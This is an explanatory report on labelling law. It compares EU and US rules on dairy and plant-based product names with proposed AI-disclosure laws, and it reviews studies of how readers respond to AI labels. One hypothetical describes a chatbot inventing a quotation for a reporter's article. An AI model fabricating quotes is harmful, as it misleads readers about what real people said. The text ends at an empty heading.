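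EU food law defines a "primary ingredient" as one that either makes up more than half of a food or is usually associated with the food's name by consumers, and the Court of Justice of the European Union quotes this definition in the French case. In most cases the label must state how much of the ingredient the food contains. Chicken could be a primary ingredient of "chicken bites" that are only 3% chicken, because the name leads people to expect it.

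The voice in the song (D) is a primary ingredient in this sense, because many listeners think of a song as something a person sings. The substitution rule from the French case also fits. Under it, a producer who replaces a component the audience expects names the substitute next to the title. Printing "AI voice" legibly beside the song's name would satisfy this rule.

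## How does dairy law treat mixtures and substitutes?

Under the EU's new meat rules, a manufacturer may add to meat but not replace any of it. Their wording closely follows that of the EU's dairy rules. The dairy rules date from 1987, so courts have had time to apply them to real products. The current version is in Part III of Annex VII to Regulation 1308/2013, as amended (EUR-Lex, 2026).

### What a manufacturer may add

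"Milk" on its own means "exclusively the normal mammary secretion obtained from one or more milkings", with no additions or extractions. Dairies may adjust the fat content and still call the product milk, as with skimmed milk. They may also change the composition in other ways, as long as they add or remove only natural constituents of milk and describe the change next to the name.

Manufacturers of milk products such as butter, cheese and yogurt may add substances needed for production, but not "for the purpose of replacing, in whole or in part, any milk constituent". A cheesemaker can add salt and rennet, but if they replace even some of the milk fat with palm oil, the product can't be called "cheese".

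Composite products, such as strawberry yogurt and garlic butter, combine a dairy product with another food. They can use a dairy name together with other words if they meet both of these conditions:

- No part of the product "takes or is intended to take the place of any milk constituent".
- Milk or a milk product is essential to the whole, either by quantity or because it gives the food its character.

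Garlic butter easily meets the second condition by quantity. A butter biscuit is mostly flour but arguably qualifies because the butter gives it its character. The Regulation doesn't set a percentage for either quantity or character.

Dairy law does set percentages for fat. Whole milk must contain at least 3.5%, semi-skimmed milk between 1.5% and 1.8%, and skimmed milk no more than 0.5%. A dairy can sell heat-treated milk that falls between these bands if the carton states the fat content. A share test works here because everything in the carton is milk and a laboratory can measure the one constituent that varies. The legislature chose a different test for mixtures with other foods, based on what the added food does.

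A manufacturer that mixes equal parts cow's milk and oat drink probably can't sell the product under a name that includes "milk". The manufacturer knows the exact proportions, and milk is plainly essential by quantity, but the oat drink takes the place of milk. The word "milk" may appear only in the description of the raw materials and in the list of ingredients.

### Why "tofu butter" is unlawful

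TofuTown, a German company, sold vegan products under names such as "Soyatoo tofu butter" and "Veggie Cheese". An association that combats unfair competition sued, and a court in Trier referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). TofuTown argued that consumers now understood the dairy words differently and that it always used them with a reference to plants.

The CJEU rejected this argument in *VSW v TofuTown* (2017). It relied on its 1999 ruling that a product cannot be called "cheese" if vegetable fat has replaced its milk fat, even if the label explains this. It reasoned that the same must apply when every milk constituent has been replaced. The rule on composite products did not cover TofuTown's products, because they contained no milk.

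The Regulation makes an exception for names whose meaning is clear from traditional usage or that clearly describe a characteristic quality of the product. The CJEU limited this exception to products on an official list, which includes coconut milk. The list has separate entries for each language. It contains the French "crème de riz" but not the English "rice cream", and the judges refused to infer one from the other. This strict reading keeps the list easy to apply, but English speakers are surely no more likely than French speakers to expect dairy cream in a product made of rice.

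The CJEU justified the ban partly as consumer protection, reasoning that qualifiers cannot "prevent with certainty any likelihood of confusion". Hardly any label could meet that standard, and the judgment cites no evidence that shoppers mistook tofu butter for butter. In *Ban on Designating Plant Products as Dairy*, Pisanello and Ferraris criticise the decision for not addressing its effects on consumer protection law.

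The other justification, fair competition among producers, is stronger. The EU legislature has wide discretion over agriculture, and the CJEU overturns a measure in this area only if it is "manifestly inappropriate". But this justification shows that the rule protects more than shoppers' understanding.

Reserving names like this would be a drastic way to regulate content. If a law reserved "novel" for books written without AI drafting, a publisher could not comply by printing "AI-drafted novel" on the cover, even if readers understood it, and would have to use another noun. The AI laws described earlier require a disclosure but do not restrict what the work can be called.

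### How Oatly lost a slogan that misled nobody

Britain kept the Regulation after leaving the EU. Oatly, a Swedish maker of oat drinks, registered "Post Milk Generation" as a UK trade mark in April 2021, and Dairy UK, the dairy industry's trade association, applied to have it declared invalid. The trade mark office rejected the argument that the slogan would mislead customers, but declared the mark invalid for oat-based food and drink because the Regulation prohibited its use. The High Court reversed that decision, and the Court of Appeal restored it.

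On 11 February 2026 the UK Supreme Court unanimously dismissed Oatly's appeal. According to the court's official summary, *Dairy UK Ltd (Respondent) v Oatly AB (Appellant)* (2026), Oatly argued that the Regulation restricts only the names of foods, and that "Post Milk Generation" is not the name of a drink. The justices held that the restriction applies whenever a company uses "milk" in respect of a food or drink that is not milk.

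The slogan could then be allowed only if it clearly described a characteristic quality of the product. The justices found that it mainly described the customers, a younger generation with concerns about milk. Even as a hint about the product, it did not make clear whether the drink contained no milk or just a little.

On this reasoning, "milk-free" would be allowed because it plainly describes the quality that the slogan only implied. It is less clear whether the CJEU would allow it, since *TofuTown* confined the exception to listed products. Oatly can keep the trade mark for T-shirts, which are not agricultural products.

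A company can therefore break the rule without deceiving anybody, even when it is distinguishing its product from milk. If a law reserved "human-written" in the same way, a publisher might not be able to advertise AI fiction as "beyond human-written", although no reader would expect a human author. The publisher would be safer describing it as "not human-written".

### The rise and fall of the filled-milk ban

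In 1923 Congress went further than restricting a name and banned filled milk from interstate commerce, even if the seller labelled it honestly. Filled milk is skimmed milk with vegetable fat, often coconut oil, in place of the butterfat. It was cheaper than ordinary canned milk and looked much like it. The Filled Milk Act declared the product injurious to health and its sale a fraud on the public.

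The health argument had some basis at the time, because butterfat contains vitamin A, which coconut oil lacks, and parents might have given the cheaper product to their children. The government prosecuted the Carolene Products Company for shipping a filled milk called Milnut, and the Supreme Court upheld the ban in *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938). The justices presumed that Congress had a rational basis for regulating commerce and did not decide whether filled milk was harmful. The company also sold a version with added vitamins, but the Court upheld the ban again in 1944 because shoppers might still confuse it with real milk.

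In *The True Story of Carolene Products* (1987), the law professor Geoffrey Miller attributed the ban to lobbying by dairy interests that wanted to remove a cheaper competitor, and argued that it had deprived poor families of a nutritious food. The lobbying may explain why Congress chose a ban when a clear label would have dealt with much of the confusion. But it doesn't prove that the stated reasons were false, since an industry can lobby for a sensible rule out of self-interest.

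In 1972 a federal court in Illinois ruled in favour of the Milnot Company, Carolene's successor. By then other imitation dairy products were crossing state lines legally, and the court found no rational reason to single out filled milk. The government did not appeal, and in 1973 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped enforcing the Act.

Filled milk's lack of vitamins had been a good reason to treat it differently, but the ban remained after the manufacturer added them. A rule that requires labels on AI-drafted news because AI makes factual errors would similarly lose its justification if the errors became rare, whereas a rule based on readers' interest in who wrote the text would still be justified. Legislators should therefore state their reason for a rule, so that others can tell when that reason no longer holds.

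### Why Americans can still buy "soy milk"

The FDA defines milk as a secretion of cows, yet accepts the name "soy milk". It explains why in its draft *Labeling of Plant-Based Milk Alternatives and Voluntary Nutrient Statements* (2023). A company may not sell a soy drink as plain "milk". But a food without its own official definition must carry its common name if it has one, and "soy milk" and "almond milk" have become common names through use. Such names, like "rice bread", may include the name of a defined food as long as they don't mislead.

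The evidence came from more than 13,000 public comments, consumer studies that some commenters submitted, and the agency's own focus groups. In one survey, about three-quarters of respondents knew that plant-based milks contain no milk, fewer than 10% thought they did contain milk, and the rest did not know. The FDA's *Plant-Based Milk and Animal Food Alternatives* (2025) adds that the agency held 12 focus groups with nearly 100 people in 2019. Most participants were not confused about the contents and called the products "milk". They also thought that "drink" and "beverage" could suggest lower quality.

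People understood the nutrition less well. In another survey, 53% of respondents believed that plant-based products with "milk" in the name are nutritionally similar to milk. That is roughly true of fortified soy milk, which the US dietary guidelines place in the dairy group, but not of most almond or oat drinks. A further survey found that people had a more favourable impression of a product's nutrition when it was called "almond milk" rather than "almond drink".

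The name can therefore make a product's origin clear and still give a false impression of its quality. The FDA dealt with the two problems separately by accepting the name and recommending a voluntary statement, such as "Contains lower amounts of calcium than milk", for products that fall short of milk nutritionally. Fortune (2023) reported that the National Milk Producers Federation (NMPF) welcomed the nutrition statements but rejected the names, while the Good Food Institute, which promotes plant-based products, objected to the extra labelling.

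The FDA also advises against using "plant-based milk" or "dairy-free milk" as a product's name, because shoppers can't tell from either name whether the drink comes from almonds or oats. For a blend, it recommends naming the largest plant ingredient first, as in "Walnut & Cashew Milk".

US law also requires the word "imitation" on a food that resembles and substitutes for another but is nutritionally inferior. Some plant-based milks fit that description. The FDA does not intend to enforce the requirement against them, because Congress wrote it in 1938 to keep people from unknowingly buying an inferior substitute, and few people mistake almond milk for dairy milk.

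The guidance is still a draft and is not binding. In January 2025 the FDA proposed a similar approach for other plant-based foods, with "soy-based cheddar cheese" as one of its examples. Senators Risch and Baldwin introduced the DAIRY PRIDE Act in July 2025 to prohibit such names (Senator Risch's office, 2026). On 20 July 2026 they and two members of the House of Representatives sent the FDA a letter asking it to withdraw the 2023 guidance (Senator Baldwin's office, 2026). NMPF (2026) supported the request on 4 August.

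The letter cites the FDA's finding that consumers do not understand the nutritional differences. That finding supports a clearer, perhaps compulsory, nutrition statement better than a ban on the name, because a shopper who buys "almond drink" would still not know how much protein it contains.

The CJEU and the FDA reached opposite conclusions about the same kind of name. The CJEU found a qualifier inadequate because it might leave some confusion, while the FDA found it adequate because most people understood it. Their tasks also differed, since the CJEU was applying a list of reserved names that the legislature had drawn up, partly to benefit producers, and the FDA was deciding whether a name in common use misleads buyers.

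### Did AI add to the work or replace part of it?

The dairy distinction could become a test for AI disclosure. AI adds to a work if the person still supplies everything the audience expects from a person, and replaces part of the work if it supplies any of that itself. The table applies this test to the five works.

| Work | The person's part | AI's part | Added or replaced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay (A) | Argument, structure and most of the wording | Corrections | Added, unless the essay is meant to show the writer's command of the language |
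| News article (B) | Notes and fact-check | Draft | Replaced the reporter's writing |
| Photograph (C) | Choice of moment and framing | Invented background where the passer-by stood | Replaced part of the recorded scene |
| Song (D) | Words and melody | Voice | Replaced the singer |
| Novel (E) | Outline and rewriting | Draft | Replaced the first draft, but unclear for the final text |

The distinction works well for the article (B). AI drafted it, and an editor's check doesn't change that, just as a food inspector can certify that filled milk is safe without turning it into milk. A dairy-style rule would therefore still require a label, whereas the EU's rule for text drops the requirement once an editor has reviewed the article. Readers who care about who chose the words will prefer the dairy-style rule to the EU's, which will appeal more to readers who mainly want accurate news.

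For the essay (A), the distinction explains, without a word count, why proofreading seems different from writing. But the result depends on what counts as a constituent. If every phrase is one, an AI system that rewrites a single clumsy phrase has replaced part of the essay. The dairy rule covers replacement "in whole or in part", so a strict version for text would come close to an any-use test. A legislator would have to choose the constituents of an essay, which chemists can list for milk, and that choice would decide most cases.

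In the photograph (C), cropping out the passer-by resembles skimming, because it removes something and adds nothing. Erasing the passer-by with the AI tool is closer to adding coconut oil, because the tool fills the gap with pavement that the camera never recorded. This supports California's decision to treat cropping more leniently than erasure, but cropping can still do harm. Dairies must disclose skimming in the milk's name, and a newspaper that crops out the only counter-protester may owe its readers a similar explanation.

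In the song (D), the AI voice clearly replaces a human one as long as listeners expect a human singer, but that expectation can change. People who buy coconut milk don't feel cheated that it contains no cow's milk. Similarly, when a singer is openly virtual, the AI voice doesn't replace a human one.

The distinction doesn't work for the novel (E). AI wrote a draft in place of the author, who then replaced much of it. If a dairy removed the coconut oil from filled milk and put the butterfat back, a chemist could confirm that the result was milk again. After a heavy rewrite, though, the AI's influence may remain in the order of the scenes or in a minor character, even if none of its sentences do.

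The requirement that milk be "essential" does not help either. The author's outline may determine the plot while the AI's draft sets the narrator's tone, and nobody can say which characterises the book. Dairy law avoids this difficulty because strawberries and yogurt contribute different things to the product, so both can be essential. The author and the AI both supplied prose. To decide whether one replaced the other, a regulator would need to know what the author would have written alone, and perhaps the author would never have finished the book.

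Additions can also do harm. Suppose a reporter writes an entire article, then asks a chatbot for a lively quotation to finish it, and the chatbot invents one. All of the reporter's work remains, but the article now quotes words that nobody said. A disclosure rule that exempted additions would not cover this case, so it would need the false-appearance test as well.

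## How much proof of deception do courts require?

The CJEU upheld the ban on "tofu butter" without evidence that the name had misled any shopper. An American court would probably have asked for such evidence, because the First Amendment protects truthful product names as well as political speech. The amendment restricts only the government, so journals and online platforms can set whatever disclosure policies they like.

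How much evidence of deception a court requires depends on whether the government is forbidding speech or compelling it, and on whether the speech is commercial. Commercial speech is, roughly, speech that proposes a sale, such as an advertisement or a package label. A newspaper or a novel is not commercial speech just because it is sold.

| What the government does | Usual test | What it must show |
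|---|---|---|
| Restricts commercial speech that is lawful and not misleading | *Central Hudson* | A substantial interest, which the restriction directly advances without going further than necessary |
| Requires a disclosure in commercial speech | *Zauderer* | The disclosure is purely factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to the government's interest and not unduly burdensome |
| Restricts or compels other speech because of its content | Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest, served by the least restrictive means |

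*Central Hudson* (1980) concerned a New York ban on advertisements that encouraged people to use electricity. The law review article *More than curiosity* (2020) divides the test from that case into four parts, starting with whether the Constitution protects the speech at all. The Constitution does not protect misleading commercial speech, so a government can ban a product name if it can prove that the name misleads. Lawsuits over food names therefore tend to depend on evidence about what shoppers understand.

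In *Zauderer* (1985), an Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The US Supreme Court let Ohio require such ads to disclose those costs. It reasoned that an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding a fact, and that Ohio did not need a survey to prove the risk of deception because the risk was obvious.

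The Court was much stricter in *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988). North Carolina required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what percentage of past collections had reached the charities. The figure was true and relevant, but the Court struck down the requirement because charitable appeals are not ordinary commercial speech and the state could have published the figures itself. It indicated that a state could still make fundraisers disclose that they were professionals. If courts treated AI disclosure the same way, a law that made novelists print the percentage of a book written by AI would be more likely to be struck down than one that required a plain statement of AI use.

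### When is curiosity about a process enough?

*International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996) is the closest precedent on laws requiring disclosure of how something was made. Vermont required labels on milk from cows treated with rBST, a synthetic growth hormone. The FDA had found no significant difference between this milk and other milk, so the label described only how it was produced.

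Vermont had good evidence that consumers wanted the label. The dissenting judge listed their reasons, as recorded by the trial court, including harm to small dairy farmers from lower prices, possible harm to cows and people, and the hormone's unknown long-term effects. But the state took no position on whether the hormone was harmful. The majority concluded that the state's only interest was "consumer curiosity", which could not justify compelling even an accurate statement. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Milk hormone labelling law enjoined appellate court* summarises the majority's view that the state needed a weightier concern, such as health or safety.

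People give similar reasons for wanting to know about AI. Some worry about illustrators' incomes, and others about invented facts or effects that nobody has measured yet. A legislature that only reported these worries could lose as Vermont did. It would do better to adopt one as its own reason and support it with evidence, such as data showing that unreviewed AI news contains more errors than other news. The same appeals court later limited *Amestoy* to laws whose only purpose is to satisfy curiosity, so one well-supported reason might be enough.

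A different appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, accepted a disclosure of origin in *American Meat Institute v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (2014). The department's 2013 rule required meat labels to show where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered. Meat companies argued that the lenient *Zauderer* test applied only to disclosures that prevent deception, and that nobody had shown that unlabelled meat deceived buyers. The full court rejected that limit on the test.

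The court still required a reason for the disclosure, and it relied on three: the long American tradition of labelling goods by country, consumers' demonstrated interest in where their food comes from, and the usefulness of the information during an outbreak of food poisoning. It did not decide whether consumer interest alone would have been enough. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, thought it would not, because a government could defend any disclosure requirement by saying that it gives consumers information. *COOL story, part 1* (Tushnet, 2014) describes deep divisions among the judges over how to frame the issue.

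AI disclosure has no such tradition, so a legislature would have to rely more on the other two kinds of reason. The meat rule is still a useful model for describing a product with several origins. A steak could be labeled "born in Canada, raised and slaughtered in the United States", and the court saw no problem with requiring that much detail. The equivalent for the news article (B) would be "reported by a person, drafted by AI, checked by an editor". When the companies objected to the word "slaughtered", the court pointed out that they could use "harvested" instead. A disclosure law that lets publishers choose among accurate phrases should also be easier to defend than one that prescribes a single word.

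### Can a state define a word and then enforce its definition?

Skimming milk removes most of its vitamin A along with the fat, and Florida reserved the name "skim milk" for products in which the dairy had replaced the vitamin. Ocheesee Creamery, a small dairy that added nothing to its milk, wanted to use the name anyway.

In *Ocheesee Creamery LLC v. Adam H. Putnam*, Judge Black (2017) ruled for the creamery on behalf of a unanimous appeals court. Florida mainly argued that a name which contradicts the official definition must be misleading. The court answered that a state could then escape First Amendment review by redefining any word it liked. Tushnet (2017), in *Ocheesee Creamery LLC v. Putnam*, quotes the court's concession that an official definition might in time become the ordinary meaning. But Florida had to prove that this had happened, and it offered no proof. The court added that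 a statement about the missing vitamin would have protected buyers without banning the name.

The ruling would make it hard for a state to reserve "human-written" for books written without any AI drafting. If the author of the novel (E) used the phrase after replacing every sentence of the AI's draft, the state would need evidence that readers understand "human-written" to exclude such a book. Without that evidence, a court would probably suggest a note about the drafting.

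Sellers can also mislead by describing what a product lacks. Ohio banned "rbST free" claims on milk and required a disclaimer beside other statements about the hormone. In *International Dairy Foods v. Boggs* (2010), a third appeals court overturned the ban. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog mostly by law professors, the court found that milk from cows treated with the hormone differed enough from milk from untreated cows that the claim was not inherently misleading. It accepted the disclaimer in principle but thought some of the rules on its placement went too far.

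California lost most of a similar dispute in *Miyoko's Kitchen v. Ross*. The state's agriculture department had told a maker of vegan butter to stop using "butter", "lactose-free", "cruelty-free" and "hormone-free". In 2021 a federal judge allowed the first three because the state had not shown that shoppers mistook a product marked "vegan" for dairy butter. The company lost on "hormone-free" because plants naturally contain hormones. A photographer who advertises "AI-free" pictures could lose for the same reason if the camera's software uses AI to process every shot.

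Turtle Island Foods, which makes the plant-based brand Tofurky, challenged several state laws on meat names with mixed results. An Arkansas law barred the company from using words such as "burger" and "sausage" on its packages, even with a qualifier. A federal judge blocked enforcement against the company in 2019 and ruled for it again in 2022. The state had no persuasive evidence of confusion, and it assumed that shoppers would read "burger" and ignore "veggie" next to it.

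Tofurky did worse in Missouri and Louisiana, mainly because courts read those laws more narrowly. In 2021 an appeals court declined to suspend Missouri's law because packages that clearly identified their contents were at little risk of prosecution. In 2023 another appeals court reversed a ruling against Louisiana's law after the state said that it applied only to sellers who actually misled consumers. Both states kept their laws, but under these narrow readings Tofurky can still sell "veggie burgers". The results are therefore less contradictory than they look, and they resemble the outcome of the French case on soy steaks.

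### The first challenges to AI disclosure laws

Most US lawsuits over AI labels concern election advertisements, where the Constitution protects speech most strongly. The leading case began with Christopher Kohls's parody of a Kamala Harris campaign video, which used an AI imitation of her voice. California's AB 2839, enacted in September 2024, prohibited "materially deceptive" audio and images of candidates that were likely to harm their prospects. It used a false-appearance test based on what a reasonable person would believe. Satirists could publish such content with a disclaimer.

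In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge Mendez (2025) struck the law down permanently on 29 August 2025, after suspending most of it the previous October. California lost because it had not proved that less restrictive methods would fail, not because it lacked evidence that deepfakes deceive. The state cited robocalls that imitated President Biden before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, among other cases, and an expert's testimony that such fakes influence voters. Mendez accepted that it had a compelling interest. But the plaintiffs' expert had pointed to crowdsourced fact-checks on social media as an alternative, and Mendez suggested that a narrower law could target lies about the time or place of voting.

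The law also had defects that a better-drafted one could avoid. It punished fakes that harmed a candidate but not fakes that flattered one, treated candidates and broadcasters more leniently, and let almost anyone who received the content sue.

California argued that satire needed only a disclaimer under the law. According to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represented Kohls, the disclaimer had to be so large that it would not fit on his videos. The judge held that it would "kill the joke" and that this alone made it an undue burden. California appealed in September 2025, but the early 2026 arguments that the group describes concern a companion law, AB 2655, which required platforms to remove deceptive content. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Mendez had rejected that law because a federal statute shields platforms from liability for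 users' posts.

Courts reached similar results twice in 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) reports a 30 January ruling against a law on the reckless distribution of deceptive election media. According to The Washington Times (2026), the judge found that the law discriminated by content and speaker and therefore presumed it invalid.

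The second case, in Montana, involved blended work. Dan Bartel, a former state legislator, had sent voters pictures of three candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun buttons. KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* quotes the law's sponsor, Senator Janet Ellis, who said that the makers "started with a real image of the candidates" and added the rest. Bartel's lawyers denied that the pictures were deepfakes. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Bartel, the state's election regulator conceded shortly before the hearing that they were satire. If its account is right, the same pictures went from suspected violations to protected satire.

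On 16 September 2026, Judge Susan Watters held that Montana's AI campaign ad law probably violates the First Amendment. The law required a disclaimer on AI-generated content about a candidate or party if the sponsor intended to injure their reputation or otherwise deceive voters (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026). The order is preliminary and protects only Bartel and his political committee (Lutey, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*, 2026).

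Minnesota can still enforce its 2023 ban on election deepfakes, but only because a challenger waited 16 months before asking for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The appeals court based its decision on that delay, not on whether the ban is constitutional. A narrower California rule, which was not part of Kohls's case, also remains in force. It requires candidates and political committees to disclose advertisements that AI created or substantially altered, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024).

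AI companies may find it harder to resist disclosures about their own products. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, asked a district court for an injunction against a California law that makes developers disclose what they trained their models on. The court refused, and Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the state has asked the appeals court to uphold the refusal. If the refusal stands, it would help defend a rule that AI providers mark their output, since that also concerns a company's own product, but it would be less help in defending a law that makes novelists label their books.

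### Is "AI-generated" a plain fact?

Even under the lenient *Zauderer* test, a compelled statement must be purely factual. In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley*, a 2019 case about mobile-phone radiation, a federal appeals court observed that a literally true statement can still mislead and so fail that requirement. The court upheld the city's notice, but a bare AI label could be open to challenge on this ground.

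An AI system generated the wording of the article (B), but people gathered and checked the facts. A reader might take "AI-generated" to mean that nobody did this work. A newspaper could argue that the label is misleading in the way the court described, but it would need evidence of how readers interpret the phrase, which experiments can provide. The longer description, which names the reporter, the AI system and the editor, avoids most of the problem.

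The label may be plainly false for the novel (E). If the author replaced nearly every sentence, AI generated an earlier text, not the one on sale. "An AI system wrote the first draft" is accurate, but the state would still have to explain why readers need to know about a draft they will never see. "AI-assisted" is also accurate, but so vague that it would hardly advance any state interest.

Courts also disagree about whether the word "uncontroversial" excludes only disputed facts or also true statements on divisive subjects. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), the D.C. Circuit struck down a requirement that companies describe some products as not found to be "conflict free", partly because the phrase implied moral blame for a war. An illustrator might argue that "AI" on a picture now implies theft or laziness. That argument seems weaker, since the label describes how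 someone made the picture and leaves the judgement to the viewer.

### Does a broader rule need a better reason?

A disclosure rule with a broad trigger is easier to challenge as going further than necessary. Under an any-use test, the writer of the corrected essay (A) would have to disclose help that deceives nobody, and the state could hardly argue that this rule is the least restrictive way to prevent deception. The rule might also fail under *Zauderer* if the state's only remaining reason for it was to satisfy readers' curiosity.

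Narrowing the trigger creates a different risk. California and Montana confined their election laws largely to content that harmed candidates, and this selectivity helped the challengers. A rule for all realistic AI video would avoid that objection but cover far more harmless material. It would also be clearer than one that depends on whether a picture might injure a candidate's "electoral prospects".

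The EU's rule for text would be especially vulnerable in an American court because it targets writing on matters of public interest, which the First Amendment protects most strongly. The exemption for reviewed text might survive because it depends on what publishers do, whereas an exemption reserved for established news organisations would look more like the special treatment of broadcasters that Mendez criticised.

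Supporters of disclosure reply that a label leaves the speaker free to publish. Ellis made this point about Montana's law: "It doesn't prohibit that from going up." Courts often agree in cases about products. *Zauderer* relies on the same idea, and the judges in *Ocheesee* treated disclosure as a better alternative to a ban. The dissent in *Amestoy* went further and argued that speech law should favour the flow of accurate information, which a truthful label increases.

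The reply is weaker when the label becomes part of the work. Small print under the article (B) leaves the article intact, but a spoken warning at the start of the song (D) changes what listeners hear. A label's size matters even in advertising. In 2019 a federal appeals court blocked a San Francisco rule requiring health warnings to fill a fifth of each advertisement for sugary drinks, because the city's own evidence suggested that a warning half that size would work. In an American court, India's abandoned requirement that a label cover a tenth of every AI picture would have needed evidence to justify that size, while a line in the song's credits would need much less.

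## What do people take an AI label to mean?

A newspaper that challenged the label "AI-generated" in an American court would need evidence of what readers take it to mean. Researchers have run many experiments on AI labels, but these address three different questions. Some test whether people mistake AI work for human work. Others test whether the mistake matters, by checking whether people judge a work differently once they know its origin. Only a few test whether a label corrects the mistake without creating a new one.

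The answers can differ. A reader might neither notice nor mind that AI had corrected the essay (A), but still take an "AI-generated" label to mean that a chatbot had written the whole thing.

### Can people recognise AI work without a label?

Even specialists find it difficult to tell human and AI text apart. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed 69 readers who knew machine learning three versions of research paper summaries: the researchers' original, a language model's revision of it, and a version the model wrote from the full paper. Readers who had to guess could not reliably tell the versions apart, although they were confident in their answers. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, was small, so text from stronger systems is probably no easier to recognise.

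*Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports that, without labels, people tend to credit the art they like to human artists, whatever its source. The study's design cannot show whether liking a picture leads people to think a person made it, or the reverse.

Readers have many chances to make this mistake. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that a detection program classified 9.1% of recent newspaper articles as wholly or partly AI-generated. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, only 4% disclosed the AI's help. Both figures depend on the detector's accuracy, and the detector could not show what the AI had done in the mixed articles.

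### Does the mistake matter to them?

AI editing alone does not seem to put people off when they read for information. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) found no general penalty for unlabelled posts that AI had refined. Akpinar's readers rated the AI-edited summaries highest for clarity, conciseness and trustworthiness, and the fully generated ones lowest. Their beliefs about a summary's origin also affected their ratings, even when those beliefs were wrong.

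Fiction is different because readers partly value the idea of a person behind it. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 experiments in which 27,491 participants read poems and stories by ChatGPT. Some were told that AI was involved, while others believed that a person had written the text alone. Knowing about the AI lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The texts were the same, so the belief alone caused the drop, which the researchers traced mainly to the work seeming less authentic.

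A smaller experiment found no reliable drop. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 participants one of two very short stories, labelled as human-written, labelled as AI-written or without an author line. The labels had little effect on enjoyment or perceived creativity, but participants thought the stories labelled as human-written had taken far longer to write. The two results are compatible, because an experiment of this size could easily miss a difference of about 6%.

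It is less clear whether the lower ratings cost writers money. In an experiment described in an *Online Appendix*, Raj and colleagues asked 864 participants whether they would give up a ten-cent bonus to read another piece by the same kind of author. The AI disclosure made no significant difference. But it also had no significant overall effect on the story's appeal in that experiment, so the result does not show that readers who dislike AI fiction will pay for it anyway.

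AI origin also seems to matter little when readers can judge an argument for themselves. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans messages about public policies, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*, reports that the messages shifted opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author. Most participants believed the labels, so the labels worked as disclosure and failed only if they were meant to make people resist the argument.

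### Which words do people connect with AI?

In 2023, Epstein and colleagues asked more than 5,100 people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China about nine possible labels. Each participant received one label and decided whether it applied to each of 20 types of content described to them. Eastwood reports in *How should AI-generated content be labeled?* that people connected "AI generated", "generated with an AI tool" and "AI manipulated" most closely with content made using AI. They connected "deepfake" and "manipulated" most closely with misleading content, whether or not AI had made it.

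"Edited" had no close connection with either group. This is a problem for blended work such as the photograph with the passer-by removed (C). "Edited" is the obvious word for that change, but it doesn't indicate that AI was involved. Translation can cause further problems, because Chinese speakers associated the word for "artificial" with human involvement, while English, Spanish and Portuguese speakers associated it with automation.

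Epstein's participants sorted descriptions and did not see labelled posts, but later experiments measured how labels affect belief. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (*Labeling AI-generated media online*, 2025) showed each of 7,579 Americans one social media post with a misleading AI-generated image, with or without a label, and asked how much they believed the post's claim. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (*Implied Authenticity Effect?*) showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half of them with real photographs, and asked whether the event in each post had happened.

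The table gives the change in belief in standard deviations, which measure how widely the answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Label | Participants | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" | Americans, October 2023 | −0.14 |
| "False" | Americans, October 2023 | −0.23 |
| "Manipulated" | Americans, October 2023 | −0.27 |
| AI-generated and could mislead people | Americans, December 2023 | −0.34 |
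| "AI-generated" | Germans, April 2025 | −0.27 |
| "Misleading" | Germans, April 2025 | −0.28 |

The label "AI-generated" describes only how somebody made an image, but people also took it as a warning that the image might be false. In the German study, it reduced belief as much as the label "Misleading" did. However, the smaller text under the "Misleading" label also mentioned AI, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effects of the two labels.

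Taking the label as a warning did no harm in these experiments, because every labelled image was fake or altered, but it could unfairly discredit an honest photograph with a small edit. In Wittenberg's second experiment, a notice that an image was "edited or digitally altered" reduced the image's credibility by 0.24 standard deviations, about as much as a notice that AI had generated it (0.23). If that also holds for genuine pictures, a label on the photograph (C) could make viewers doubt that the protest took place, even though AI had removed only one pedestrian.

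The labels had less influence on what people said they would do. "AI-generated" had no significant effect on Americans' willingness to share the post in either of Wittenberg's experiments, whereas "Manipulated" and "False" reduced it in the first experiment. A legislator who wants to slow the spread of fakes therefore has a reason to prefer a label that marks the content as false, though a statement of origin is enough if the aim is to inform.

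### Do readers assume that AI did everything?

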